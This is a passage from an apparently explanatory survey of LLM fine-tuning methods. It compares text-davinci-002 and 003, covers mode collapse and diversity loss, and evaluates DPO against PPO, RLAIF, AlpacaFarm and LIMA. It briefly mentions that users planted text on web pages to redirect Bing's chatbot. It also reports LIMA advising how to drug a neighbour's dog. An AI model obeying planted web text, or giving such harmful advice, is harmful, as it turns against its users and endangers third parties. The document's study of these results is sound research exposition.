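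The figure of 100 pieces of feedback does not include the human data used to train InstructGPT, which generated both the first summaries and the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper for this model, but they used the API before text-davinci-003 appeared, so their 175B model was almost certainly trained on demonstrations alone or with FeedME, not with PPO. Their fine-tuned GPT-3 therefore learned from the outputs of a model already trained on thousands of human-written answers and, if that model was trained with FeedME, on an unknown number of top-rated samples.

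## text-davinci-002 compared with text-davinci-003

On 28 November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with PPO against a reward model. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, was a FeedME model. People outside OpenAI could use both through the API, so they could compare the two models' answers to the same prompts.

### Scale's tests

Scale had an interest in the result of its comparison. It had supplied the human feedback for the new model, and it used the tests to promote Spellbook, its tool for building applications on language models.

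The models first had to sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four labelled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 got 87.2% right and text-davinci-002 got 91.6%, a difference of 11 reviews. With no examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy rose to about what text-davinci-002 had scored with four, and was over 30% higher than text-davinci-002's. Scale doesn't give either model's score without examples, and "30%" could mean a relative difference or percentage points, which would put text-davinci-002 at roughly 70% or 60%. Either way, text-davinci-002 needed examples to do this task well.

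Scale also compared the models' explanations in a sample of 100, and its workers judged text-davinci-003's better about 75% of the time, even though text-davinci-002 had an example to follow. Text-davinci-003 could also write rhyming poems, which text-davinci-002 mostly failed to do, and it came closer to iambic pentameter.

Text-davinci-003 also wrote summaries about 65% longer than text-davinci-002's when Scale had both models summarise the openings of 60 long Wikipedia articles. When asked for a single sentence, text-davinci-003 averaged 42 words and never wrote fewer than 32, while text-davinci-002 averaged 23. Scale thought the extra text was usually useful but still recommended text-davinci-002 where brevity mattered. As with the Reddit summaries, a judge who likes fuller answers might prefer text-davinci-003 partly for its length.

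### An independent comparison

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested six OpenAI models on 21 public datasets. They concluded that text-davinci-003 was about as good as text-davinci-002 on most tasks but worse at classifying sentiment and at recognising whether two sentences mean the same thing. In their view, RLHF made the model's responses more human-like but did little to improve its understanding of these tasks.

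Their detailed scores are less tidy. The table gives averages over three prompts, and higher is better.

| Task | Model | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | text-davinci-002 | 78.6 | 58.8 | 82.7 |
| | text-davinci-003 | 66.8 | 88.2 | 89.6 |
| Opinions about laptop features | text-davinci-002 | 86.4 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
| | text-davinci-003 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
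| Finding names in news text (CoNLL 2003) | text-davinci-002 | 54.7 | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| | text-davinci-003 | 50.5 | 52.4 | 57.7 |

On SQuAD, text-davinci-003 scored 12 points below text-davinci-002 with no examples and 29 points above it with one. This is the reverse of Scale's result, in which the new model did best without examples. The scoring method probably explains part of the difference. SQuAD's reference answers are short phrases, and Ye and colleagues note that the automatic score penalises a chat model for replying in full sentences, even when they contain the right answer. An example shows the model how short its answer should be. Text-davinci-002's score with one example also varied by about 20 points either way depending on the wording of the prompt.

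Ye and colleagues' ranking of the two models depends on the setting. When the prompt contains no examples, they list text-davinci-003 as the best of the models at matching sentences, but they later call it inferior to text-davinci-002 on two tasks, including this one. They also ran text-davinci-002 on at most 1,000 items per dataset and text-davinci-003 on all items.

### What else may have changed

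None of these differences can be attributed to PPO alone. At least eight months separated the two models, and according to its model index, OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data available at the time. Text-davinci-003 may therefore have learned from newer demonstrations and a wider range of customers' prompts.

The starting point for text-davinci-003 is also unknown. Ye and colleagues describe it as an improved version of text-davinci-002. If PPO started from that model, the comparison measures what PPO adds to FeedME. If PPO started from a model trained only on demonstrations, the comparison measures the effect of replacing FeedME with PPO. OpenAI may also have made unpublished changes, such as extra pretraining. The tests are useful for choosing between the models, but they are weak evidence about how the training methods compare.

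### Measuring variety

Accuracy scores also miss something that users of both models noticed, which was that the models often gave nearly the same answer every time. Entropy is a standard measure of this kind of variety:

H = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y), summed over the possible answers.

If a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, the entropy of its answers is 1 bit. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.47 bits, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.08 bits. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero.

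In theory, filtering and RLHF both reduce entropy when they favour a few good answers. In the earlier worked example with answers A, B and C, the starting model has an entropy of 1.49 bits. Two rounds of filtering reduce this to 0.87 bits, and RLHF with β = 0.5 reduces it to 0.86 bits. On this account, the size of the reduction depends on how strongly training favours the best answers, whichever method is used.

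With the penalties used in practice, the ideal RLHF model very strongly favours answers with higher reward. At β = 0.05, as in the Reddit experiments, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million. People would prefer that answer in only 73% of comparisons, but the model would almost never give the other one. PPO runs normally stop well before this point.

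### Mode collapse in text-davinci-002

The forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) drew attention to text-davinci-002's drastic bias towards particular outputs, which it calls "mode collapse". When asked "Are bugs real?", the model kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving each successive token a probability above 99%. It used almost the same template to answer "Are AIs real?".

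When prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci, the original GPT-3, spread probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, its most likely number changed, usually to 33 or 42, and the probability of that number ranged from about 10% to 70%. Text-davinci-002 favoured the highest face even when the prompt presented the number as the roll of a fair die. However, when the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 spread probability more evenly than davinci.

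Two further experiments suggested that the model had not simply become more confident in general. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the answer about bugs, and at 1.9 the text soon turned to nonsense without first becoming more varied. The writer also changed the answer partway through and let the model continue. After the writer inserted a remark about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the model still ended with exactly the same sentence as before, that it was up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real.

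The post originally attributed the behavior it described to RLHF, but the writer later corrected this, so its observations are evidence about a FeedME model. Its comparison of text-davinci-002 with davinci doesn't isolate the effect of FeedME, because text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, the pretrained GPT-3.5 model, rather than on davinci.

In early 2023, other researchers repeated some of the tests with code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the pretrained model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two fine-tuned ones. The researchers also revisited a story in which the narrator, a lawyer hired by an AI, repeatedly walked out in text-davinci-002's completions. With davinci, the narrator left in 6 of 10 attempts, although they sampled it at a temperature of 0.3, which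 reduces variety in any model.

They suggested that RLHF's KL penalty might preserve entropy, while ordinary SFT has no such penalty. They also doubted that text-davinci-002 had learned the behavior from samples written by RLHF models, since text-davinci-003 didn't show it. But OpenAI must have collected those samples before text-davinci-003 existed, and earlier PPO models may have behaved differently.

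A user who had written poetry with all three generations of model disagreed. In that user's experience, davinci was the most varied and text-davinci-003 by far the least. The newer models kept rhyming even when told not to, so the rhyming that Scale admired may also be a sign of reduced variety. The user argued that the entropy of individual tokens can miss this kind of sameness, because stories that all end in a wedding party are alike even if the model reaches that ending in many different ways.

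### A controlled comparison

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) avoided the unknowns of OpenAI's products by using models trained on known data. For summarisation, they trained LLaMA-7B on the demonstrations and comparisons from the 2020 Reddit experiment. They compared SFT, best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, and PPO starting from the SFT model. For instruction following, they used existing LLaMA-7B models from the AlpacaFarm project, for which text-davinci-003 had written the SFT demonstrations.

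Each model's score was how often GPT-4 preferred its output to a reference answer. On Reddit posts, best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The order was the same on news articles, which none of the models had trained on, and quality fell by a similar amount for all three. RLHF produced better summaries than SFT on both kinds of text, but it did not generalize better to the new one.

On instruction following, by contrast, RLHF beat best-of-16, and both beat SFT. All three generalized about equally well to a moderately different set of instructions. On requests with several linked steps, such as listing the contents of a first-aid kit and explaining why each item matters, quality fell much less for RLHF than for the other two. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as prompts become less like the training data.

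The team compared GPT-4's verdicts with human judgments on 25 prompts from each test set. On the news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. The human judges preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it doesn't confirm that people saw the same gap.

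To measure variety, the team sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They scored differences in wording, in meaning (using numerical representations of sentences) and in logic (whether sentences contradicted or implied each other). They then scored a set containing one summary of each post in the same way. The exact figures below are for a second family of models, which are based on the 6.7B version of OPT and use best-of-64.

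| Variety in | SFT, same post | RLHF, same post | SFT, different posts | RLHF, different posts | Best-of-64, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

When given the same post 16 times, the RLHF model wrote almost the same summary each time. The LLaMA models showed the same pattern in wording and meaning, but not in logic.

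There is much weaker evidence that RLHF also makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike. Kirk and colleagues found a small drop in variety across prompts with LLaMA and most of the smaller OPT models, which they describe as the first rigorous demonstration of this effect. They found no drop with OPT at 6.7B. Best-of-n used the same reward model and kept about as much variety across prompts as SFT, so the reward model alone probably didn't cause the drop where it occurred.

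Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.5 and 1.0 made the summaries of each post less varied and generally worse. Under the formula for the ideal RLHF model, a stronger penalty should increase variety by keeping the model closer to its more varied starting point, so the loss of variety must come partly from how PPO training works in practice.

These results support only limited conclusions about models like text-davinci-003. The team found no meaningful differences in variety between the instruction-following models, but thought its measures might not suit their longer answers. The SFT summarisers had also learned from thousands of Reddit users who wrote in different ways and often badly, and some of the variety in the models' output came from poor summaries.

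### Data as a cause

Later studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) notes that Dang and colleagues (2025) traced it to SFT in reasoning tasks, while Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) saw the steepest drop after DPO in storytelling. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that RL with a KL penalty steers a model toward a single kind of answer by design, much as the calculation with β = 0.05 suggests.

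Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as well as the method. They studied the 7B versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released the training data and the model from each stage. Two of its lines, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and then RL with automatic checks. A third, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages. The table shows the change in variety of meaning across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

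| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT caused nearly all the narrowing, and RL slightly reversed it. The SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models. Instruct's SFT data came from a wider range of sources, and Instruct narrowed less at this stage. This is good evidence that SFT on model-written answers can narrow a model severely without any reward model, which makes text-davinci-002's behaviour less mysterious. The evidence that the breadth of the data caused the difference is weaker, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model and partly undid that model's narrowing. RL-Zero's result is also of little use for understanding RLHF, since a program that checks answers doesn't reward one style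 over another.

The measurements support the poetry user's complaint about entropy. In the Think model's stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A GPT-4.1 judge still preferred these stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

A model's outputs can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes, which is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers by looking only at correct answers. On a test of following exact formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so the model's correct answers had also become less varied. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% of the drop remained.

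### The dispute over ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared two days after text-davinci-003 and became far more popular than any earlier OpenAI product. This led to an argument in early 2023 about RLHF's commercial value. Paul Christiano, who had helped write OpenAI's summarisation and InstructGPT papers, considered it a minor factor. He thought imitation worked nearly as well and that developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder methods. One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

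Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than text-davinci-002. He argued that GPT-3 was the wrong baseline because the underlying model had improved considerably by GPT-3.5. He expected that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. A developer who had used the API most days for a year found the improvement from davinci to text-davinci-002 much clearer than the improvement to text-davinci-003, which gives this view some support. Others attributed ChatGPT's effect to its free and convenient chat page.

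The critic mainly objected that good dialogues are hard to write, especially ones that teach a chatbot not to say offensive things, a problem that had made earlier chatbots fail. Christiano answered that demonstrations give a developer finer control over behaviour than ratings do, although he agreed that SFT gives worse results overall. They still disagreed about whether the difference was large enough to determine whether a product succeeded.

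The tests by Scale and by Ye and colleagues are consistent with a modest gap in average performance, but a company can lose more from a few alarming conversations than it gains from a few points of accuracy. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unviable. The critic believed, based on an outsider's guess, that Microsoft had trained it on dialogues without RLHF. Bing's chatbot also read web pages, and some users planted text for it to find, a kind of attack that ChatGPT did not yet face.

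## AlpacaFarm's test of several methods on the same ratings (2023)

OpenAI's models could not be used to measure how much PPO adds to FeedME, because they differed in data and starting point as well as training method. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wrote their own versions of the competing methods and used each to train the same small model on the same set of comparisons.

### The data and the raters

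The small model was LLaMA-7B. The prompts came from Alpaca, an earlier dataset of 52,000 instructions with answers by text-davinci-003. Dubois and colleagues used 10,000 of these instructions and answers for SFT. The SFT model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and raters picked the better one. The team set aside 2,000 more instructions for tuning and 20,000 unlabeled ones for methods that need extra prompts.

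The researchers gave 34 crowdworkers a test of 25 comparisons and hired as raters the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. The 10,000 training comparisons cost about $3,000, and evaluating each finished model cost another $242. To make experiments cheaper, the team built 13 simulated raters by prompting GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 in different ways. A thousand simulated judgements cost $12, compared with $300 for human ones.

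The simulated raters agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Neither figure is far above the 50% expected by chance.

For training, the team also reversed a random 25% of the simulated choices to imitate the inconsistency of real raters. With human comparisons, optimising too hard against the reward model eventually lowered the win rate, as in the Reddit experiments. The same happened with the noisy simulated comparisons, but not with those from a single GPT-4 prompt, which were much more consistent. With that prompt as the rater, best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the result with human raters.

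### Seven ways to use the comparisons

All seven methods start from the model trained on 10,000 demonstrations. The first three learn directly from the comparisons, while the other four use a reward model trained on those comparisons.

- Binary FeedME continues SFT on the preferred answer in each pair.
- Binary reward conditioning runs SFT on both answers, with a label in front of each to mark it as preferred or rejected. Users later prompt the model with the "preferred" label.
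- DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
- Best-of-n samples from the SFT model, as in WebGPT.
- Expert iteration uses best-of-n to answer new prompts and then runs SFT on the selected answers. The team did one round.
- Quark repeatedly samples answers, groups them by reward and trains on the top group, with a KL penalty.
- PPO starts from the SFT model and uses a KL penalty, as in InstructGPT.

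The judges compared each model's answers with text-davinci-003's on 805 instructions. In the table's human column, people provided both the ratings used for training and the final judgments, while simulated raters provided both in the simulated column. The team did not train ChatGPT or the original LLaMA, so only the judges differ between the columns for these two models. The standard errors are at most 1.8 percentage points.

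| Method | Human win rate | Simulated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DPO | Not tested | 46.8% |
| ChatGPT, told to be brief | 52.9% | 61.4% |
| Best-of-n | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Binary FeedME | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| Quark | Not tested | 35.6% |
| Binary reward conditioning | Not tested | 32.4% |
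| LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning | 6.5% | 11.3% |

The paper labels best-of-n as best-of-1024, but elsewhere it gives 51% as the human result for best-of-16 and describes about 16 samples as the best choice.

Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two columns, where 1 would mean the same order. Much of this agreement comes from easy cases, such as ranking untuned LLaMA last. For the models the team trained itself, the correlation is 0.94, but there are only six of them.

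### What the reward model added

Binary FeedME matched plain SFT with simulated raters, but its win rate was 6 points lower with human raters. Extending SFT from 10,000 demonstrations to all 52,000 raised the simulated win rate by 2.5 points but lowered the human one by 3.6. Most of the improvement over the original LLaMA came from the first 10,000 demonstrations, which raised the human win rate from 7% to 44%.

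Expert iteration and binary FeedME both run SFT on selected answers, and both depend on the same 10,000 comparisons. With a reward model, expert iteration could choose from 16 answers per prompt instead of two, and could use 20,000 prompts that no person had labelled. Its human win rate was 8 points higher than binary FeedME's, but only 1.4 points higher than plain SFT's. Best-of-n beat plain SFT by 6.4 points, so the model trained by expert iteration learned only a small part of the improvement in the answers it copied. Generating those answers took about four hours on eight GPUs, before fine-tuning, while PPO reached its best performance in less than two hours.

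Text-davinci-003 had written the demonstrations, so PPO's 55.1% suggests that PPO probably made the model better than its demonstrator in these raters' judgment.

Length may account for much of this lead. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, best-of-16's 565 and PPO's 683. Human raters chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and simulated raters 64%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates in the table imply that people would prefer PPO's answers to the SFT model's about 61% of the time, close to the rate at which they chose the longer answer. But people liked Binary FeedME's answers less than the SFT model's, even though Binary FeedME's were a third longer, averaging 371 characters.

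The ranking of PPO above ChatGPT also depends on length, since the researchers had asked ChatGPT for short answers. Without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 in a related automatic test, while the PPO model won 44%. Longer answers could also contain more mistakes. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model replied that the German people had. The PPO model trained on human comparisons gave a short history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether their methods improved accuracy.

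AlpacaFarm acknowledges testing only one base model and relatively simple, single-turn instructions. Its simulated comparisons were better for ranking methods than for training a model that people prefer. When people judged the results, PPO trained on the noisy simulated comparisons won only 43% of the time, about the same as plain SFT. PPO trained on choices made by GPT-4 with a single prompt won 50%.

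### Learning from the rejected answer

DPO shows how much information binary FeedME throws away. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the earlier formula for the ideal RLHF model:

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model's probabilities:

r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z.

Calculating Z would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

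P(a beats b) = σ(β log(p*(a)/p₀(a)) − β log(p*(b)/p₀(b))).

DPO replaces the unknown ideal model p* with the model in training, p, and fits it to the comparisons in the same way as a reward model:

DPO loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − β log(p(b)/p₀(b)).

Here a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one, and the loss is averaged over the comparisons. DPO therefore needs no new samples during training. Each update moves the model's parameters in the direction

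β · σ(−m) · (∇log p(a) − ∇log p(b)).

The symbol ∇ means the direction that raises a quantity fastest, so the first term in the brackets raises the probability of a and the second lowers the probability of b. SFT on the preferred answer has only the first term. The weight σ(−m) starts at 0.5, when p equals p₀, and shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, removing this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

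The earlier example with answers A, B and C illustrates the difference. Suppose the starting model writes two independent answers to each prompt, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Answer | Starting probability | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers | Target of DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
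| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Binary FeedME copies the third column, in which A is still the most common answer. A often wins simply because the model writes it so often, including in pairs where both answers are A. The rejected answers show that A loses far more often than it wins, while C wins about three times as often as it loses. With enough comparisons, DPO can use both facts to reach the same target as RLHF. Because Binary FeedME has only a small effect here, its poor result in AlpacaFarm is weak evidence about OpenAI's FeedME, which used a much stricter filter.

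In AlpacaFarm's simulated test, DPO matched PPO and beat binary FeedME by 10 points using the same pairs. DPO has no separate reward model, so this result weakens Dubois and colleagues' suggestion that one may be important. Using the rejected answers is not enough to score well, however, because reward conditioning also used them and scored lowest of any method.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. The common practice of making the two answers more different helps largely because it tends to improve the preferred answer. Developers may therefore need rejected answers for contrast but not have to choose them very carefully.

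### Early results for DPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit summaries and comparisons from 2020, using GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the Reddit users' about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. SFT on the preferred summaries, the same method as binary FeedME, did not significantly improve on the original SFT model.

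PPO may have been an unusually weak baseline in this test. People preferred its summaries to the SFT model's only 57% of the time. PPO's advantage was much larger when GPT-4 was the judge, with a win rate of 73% under a simple prompt and 68% under one that also asked which summary was more concise. The researchers added the second prompt because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

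Another weakness of DPO is that its loss can fall even if both answers become less likely, because only the difference between them matters. If the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's falls to a tenth, m rises by 1.6β. The lost probability must go to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has compared. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three answers in which DPO's loss is at its minimum once one answer has probability zero, however the model divides the remaining probability between the other two. PPO can sample an unfamiliar answer during training and lower its probability if the reward model scores it badly.

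Developers have adjusted DPO to limit these problems. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers to keep the model from drifting far from the preference data. Because plain DPO uses only the order of two answers, the developers also used a variant that learns the gap between the reward model's scores for them.

### Repeated filtering in place of PPO

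Expert iteration in AlpacaFarm collected samples only once, from the SFT model, but Mukobi and colleagues designed SuperHF to collect them throughout training. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, typically 16, and the reward model picks the best. The model takes one SFT step on the selected answers and then writes new ones. The loss also includes a penalty, β · KL(p₀ ‖ p), which grows if the model stops giving answers that the starting model gave. Without this penalty, the model reached the highest rewards but wrote nearly the same thing every time. With β = 0.35, its rewards were slightly lower, but it kept almost all of its original variety.

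In a hyperparameter sweep, SuperHF raised the reward in 85% of its runs, far more often than PPO did. With good settings, the two methods were about equally stable across 20 random seeds. Starting from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, SuperHF also scored higher than PPO on a reward model that neither was trained against.

The evidence on answer quality is less clear. GPT-4, rather than people, judged 640 pairs of answers from eight models, and SuperHF had the highest overall rating. But GPT-4's preferences were circular: SuperHF beat Alpaca, Alpaca beat the team's FeedME model, and FeedME beat SuperHF. Both PPO models had lower ratings than FeedME, whereas PPO ranked above FeedME in AlpacaFarm. The team had spent months and hundreds of runs getting PPO to work acceptably, so its low ratings may partly reflect a weak baseline. SuperHF also took about six times as long to train as PPO.

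### Comparisons made by a model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues asked whether the raters need to be people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the comparisons. The team had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 write out its reasoning and then choose the better answer in each pair. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order could affect its choice. They then trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a much smaller PaLM 2. For RLHF, they used the existing human labels for the same pairs.

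People judged the finished models:

| Test | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over SFT | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over SFT | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The SFT model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. In direct comparisons, people preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Both methods made answers longer but still beat SFT after a correction for length. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds gave no improvement over human labels alone.

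RLAIF beat SFT on 68% of summaries even when the labelling model was the same size as the model being trained. The process still depended on people, because the researchers chose the labelling prompts by how well the results matched human choices.

AlpacaFarm's PPO model scored 55% when trained on human comparisons and 50% when trained on GPT-4's. One possible reason this differs from Lee and colleagues' result is that AlpacaFarm's judges came from the same group as its human raters. Lee and colleagues used human labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier, so their judges were probably different people from the labelers, with somewhat different tastes.

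### Filtering, DPO and PPO since 2024

Later comparisons generally put well-tuned PPO slightly ahead of DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models with both methods on the same kind of preference data. According to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), switching from DPO to PPO improved results by 2.5%, while better preference data improved them by 8%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that on Anthropic's dialogue data, PPO won 42% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and DPO won 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-4's judgments can exaggerate differences between methods, as Rafailov and colleagues' human test showed.

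DPO's results also depend on where the pairs come from. *RS-DPO* (2024) used a reward model to find the best and worst of a model's own samples. Training with DPO on these pairs worked better than training on the same number of pairs from the original dataset.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tests filtering against reinforcement learning more directly, although with an automatic check instead of human preferences. It trained two versions of a 4B model on a synthetic counting task. One learned only from its own correct answers, and the other used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for its prompt. With the same prompts and number of samples, GRPO's test accuracy was 8.4 percentage points higher on easy prompts and 9.2 points higher on a mixed set. On a third, curated set, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of filtering closed about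 30% of that gap. This supports repeated filtering, as in SuperHF, over a single round, but most of the gap remained.

The ranking of methods can also change with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) measured gains on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. At 1.5B parameters, a form of reinforcement learning gained 26.8 percentage points, SFT 23.2 and DPO 17.9. At 7B, SFT gained only 0.6 points and DPO 8.0. SimPO, a variant of DPO that the review recommends as a default, did much worse than DPO at 1.5B and slightly better at 7B. Rankings from a single 7B model, such as AlpacaFarm's, may therefore not hold at other sizes.

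For learning from human preferences, the evidence favours DPO or PPO over a single round of SFT on the better answer in each pair. The choice between DPO and PPO is closer and depends on tuning, the quality of the comparisons and how well they cover the answers the model might give. DPO remains in use partly because it is simpler and needs less compute. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes using SFT followed by DPO for the 8B and 32B models.

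## How far demonstrations alone can go: LIMA and Llama 2 (2023)

The methods in AlpacaFarm all started from the same 10,000 demonstrations and differed in how they used comparisons. In 2023, two groups at Meta took opposite views on whether to put the effort into demonstrations instead. One trained LIMA on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations and no comparisons. The other stopped collecting demonstrations for its Llama 2 chat models after 27,540 and went on to collect more than 1.4 million comparisons.

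### Choosing 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65B version of LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. They wanted the prompts to be varied and the answers to share one style, that of a helpful assistant. The examples came from five places:

- 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites
- 200 how-to articles from wikiHow
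- 150 pieces of creative writing from a Reddit forum
- 50 tasks from a public collection
- 200 prompts that the researchers wrote and answered themselves

LIMA took the highest-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer to each only if users had given it a score of at least 10. It discarded answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. The researchers also wrote some answers themselves, and these often acknowledged the question before answering it because early tests suggested that this format helped.

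LIMA therefore used no ratings of model-written answers, but it still relied on people's judgements. Stack Exchange's voters and the researchers removed weak demonstrations before training, much as FeedME's labellers removed weak samples. As with InstructGPT, the loss on held-out text got worse while the answers got better. The researchers therefore chose by hand when to stop training, using 50 held-out prompts to pick a version from between the 5th and 10th passes through the training data.

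### LIMA's results

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They could also call a tie.

| Other model | LIMA's answer equal or better | Other model's answer better |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |
| Google's Bard | 58% | 42% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |

The middle column includes ties, so it is higher than LIMA's win rate. With only 300 prompts, each figure has a 95% margin of error of five or six percentage points, and the results for Claude and GPT-4 are too close to tell apart.

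LIMA did better than text-davinci-003 overall, but the two models had different pretraining, and Zhou and colleagues did not train LLaMA-65B with RLHF for comparison, so the result doesn't show that 1,000 demonstrations work better than RLHF. Their comparison with Alpaca is cleaner because they fine-tuned the same LLaMA-65B on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. People tended to prefer the answers from LIMA, which was trained on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations.

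The test prompts may have favored LIMA by resembling its training examples. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts, and although different people wrote the training prompts, the two groups had been in close contact beforehand. Of the 50 test prompts the researchers examined, 43 had a training example with a related format. They rated 50% of LIMA's answers to those 50 prompts as excellent and 12% as failures. On 20 prompts with no related example, they rated 45% as excellent and 20% as failures.

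LIMA was less reliable on sensitive requests. Its training data included only 13 examples of refusing all or part of a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a medicine and explained how to give it.

### Quality, variety and quantity

To find out what made the examples effective, Zhou and colleagues trained 7B models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade their answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. It also scored higher than one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The researchers attribute the second result to the greater variety of Stack Exchange's prompts, though the two sites differ in other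 ways.

Adding more filtered Stack Exchange examples made no difference, even when the dataset grew 16-fold. The experiment tested only one source of data and one measure of quality, a general helpfulness grade, which could miss improvements in accuracy or reasoning.

LIMA was first trained without any multi-turn conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 multi-turn conversations to the training data cut its failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46 and raised the share of excellent answers from 45% to 76%.

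Zhou and colleagues explain these results with their "superficial alignment hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. The experiment with thirty conversations supports the hypothesis, because so few examples are unlikely to teach a model how conversation works. The preference tests are weaker support, because people may prefer an answer for its style even when the model lacks the knowledge to get it right.

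### Llama 2's rounds of filtering

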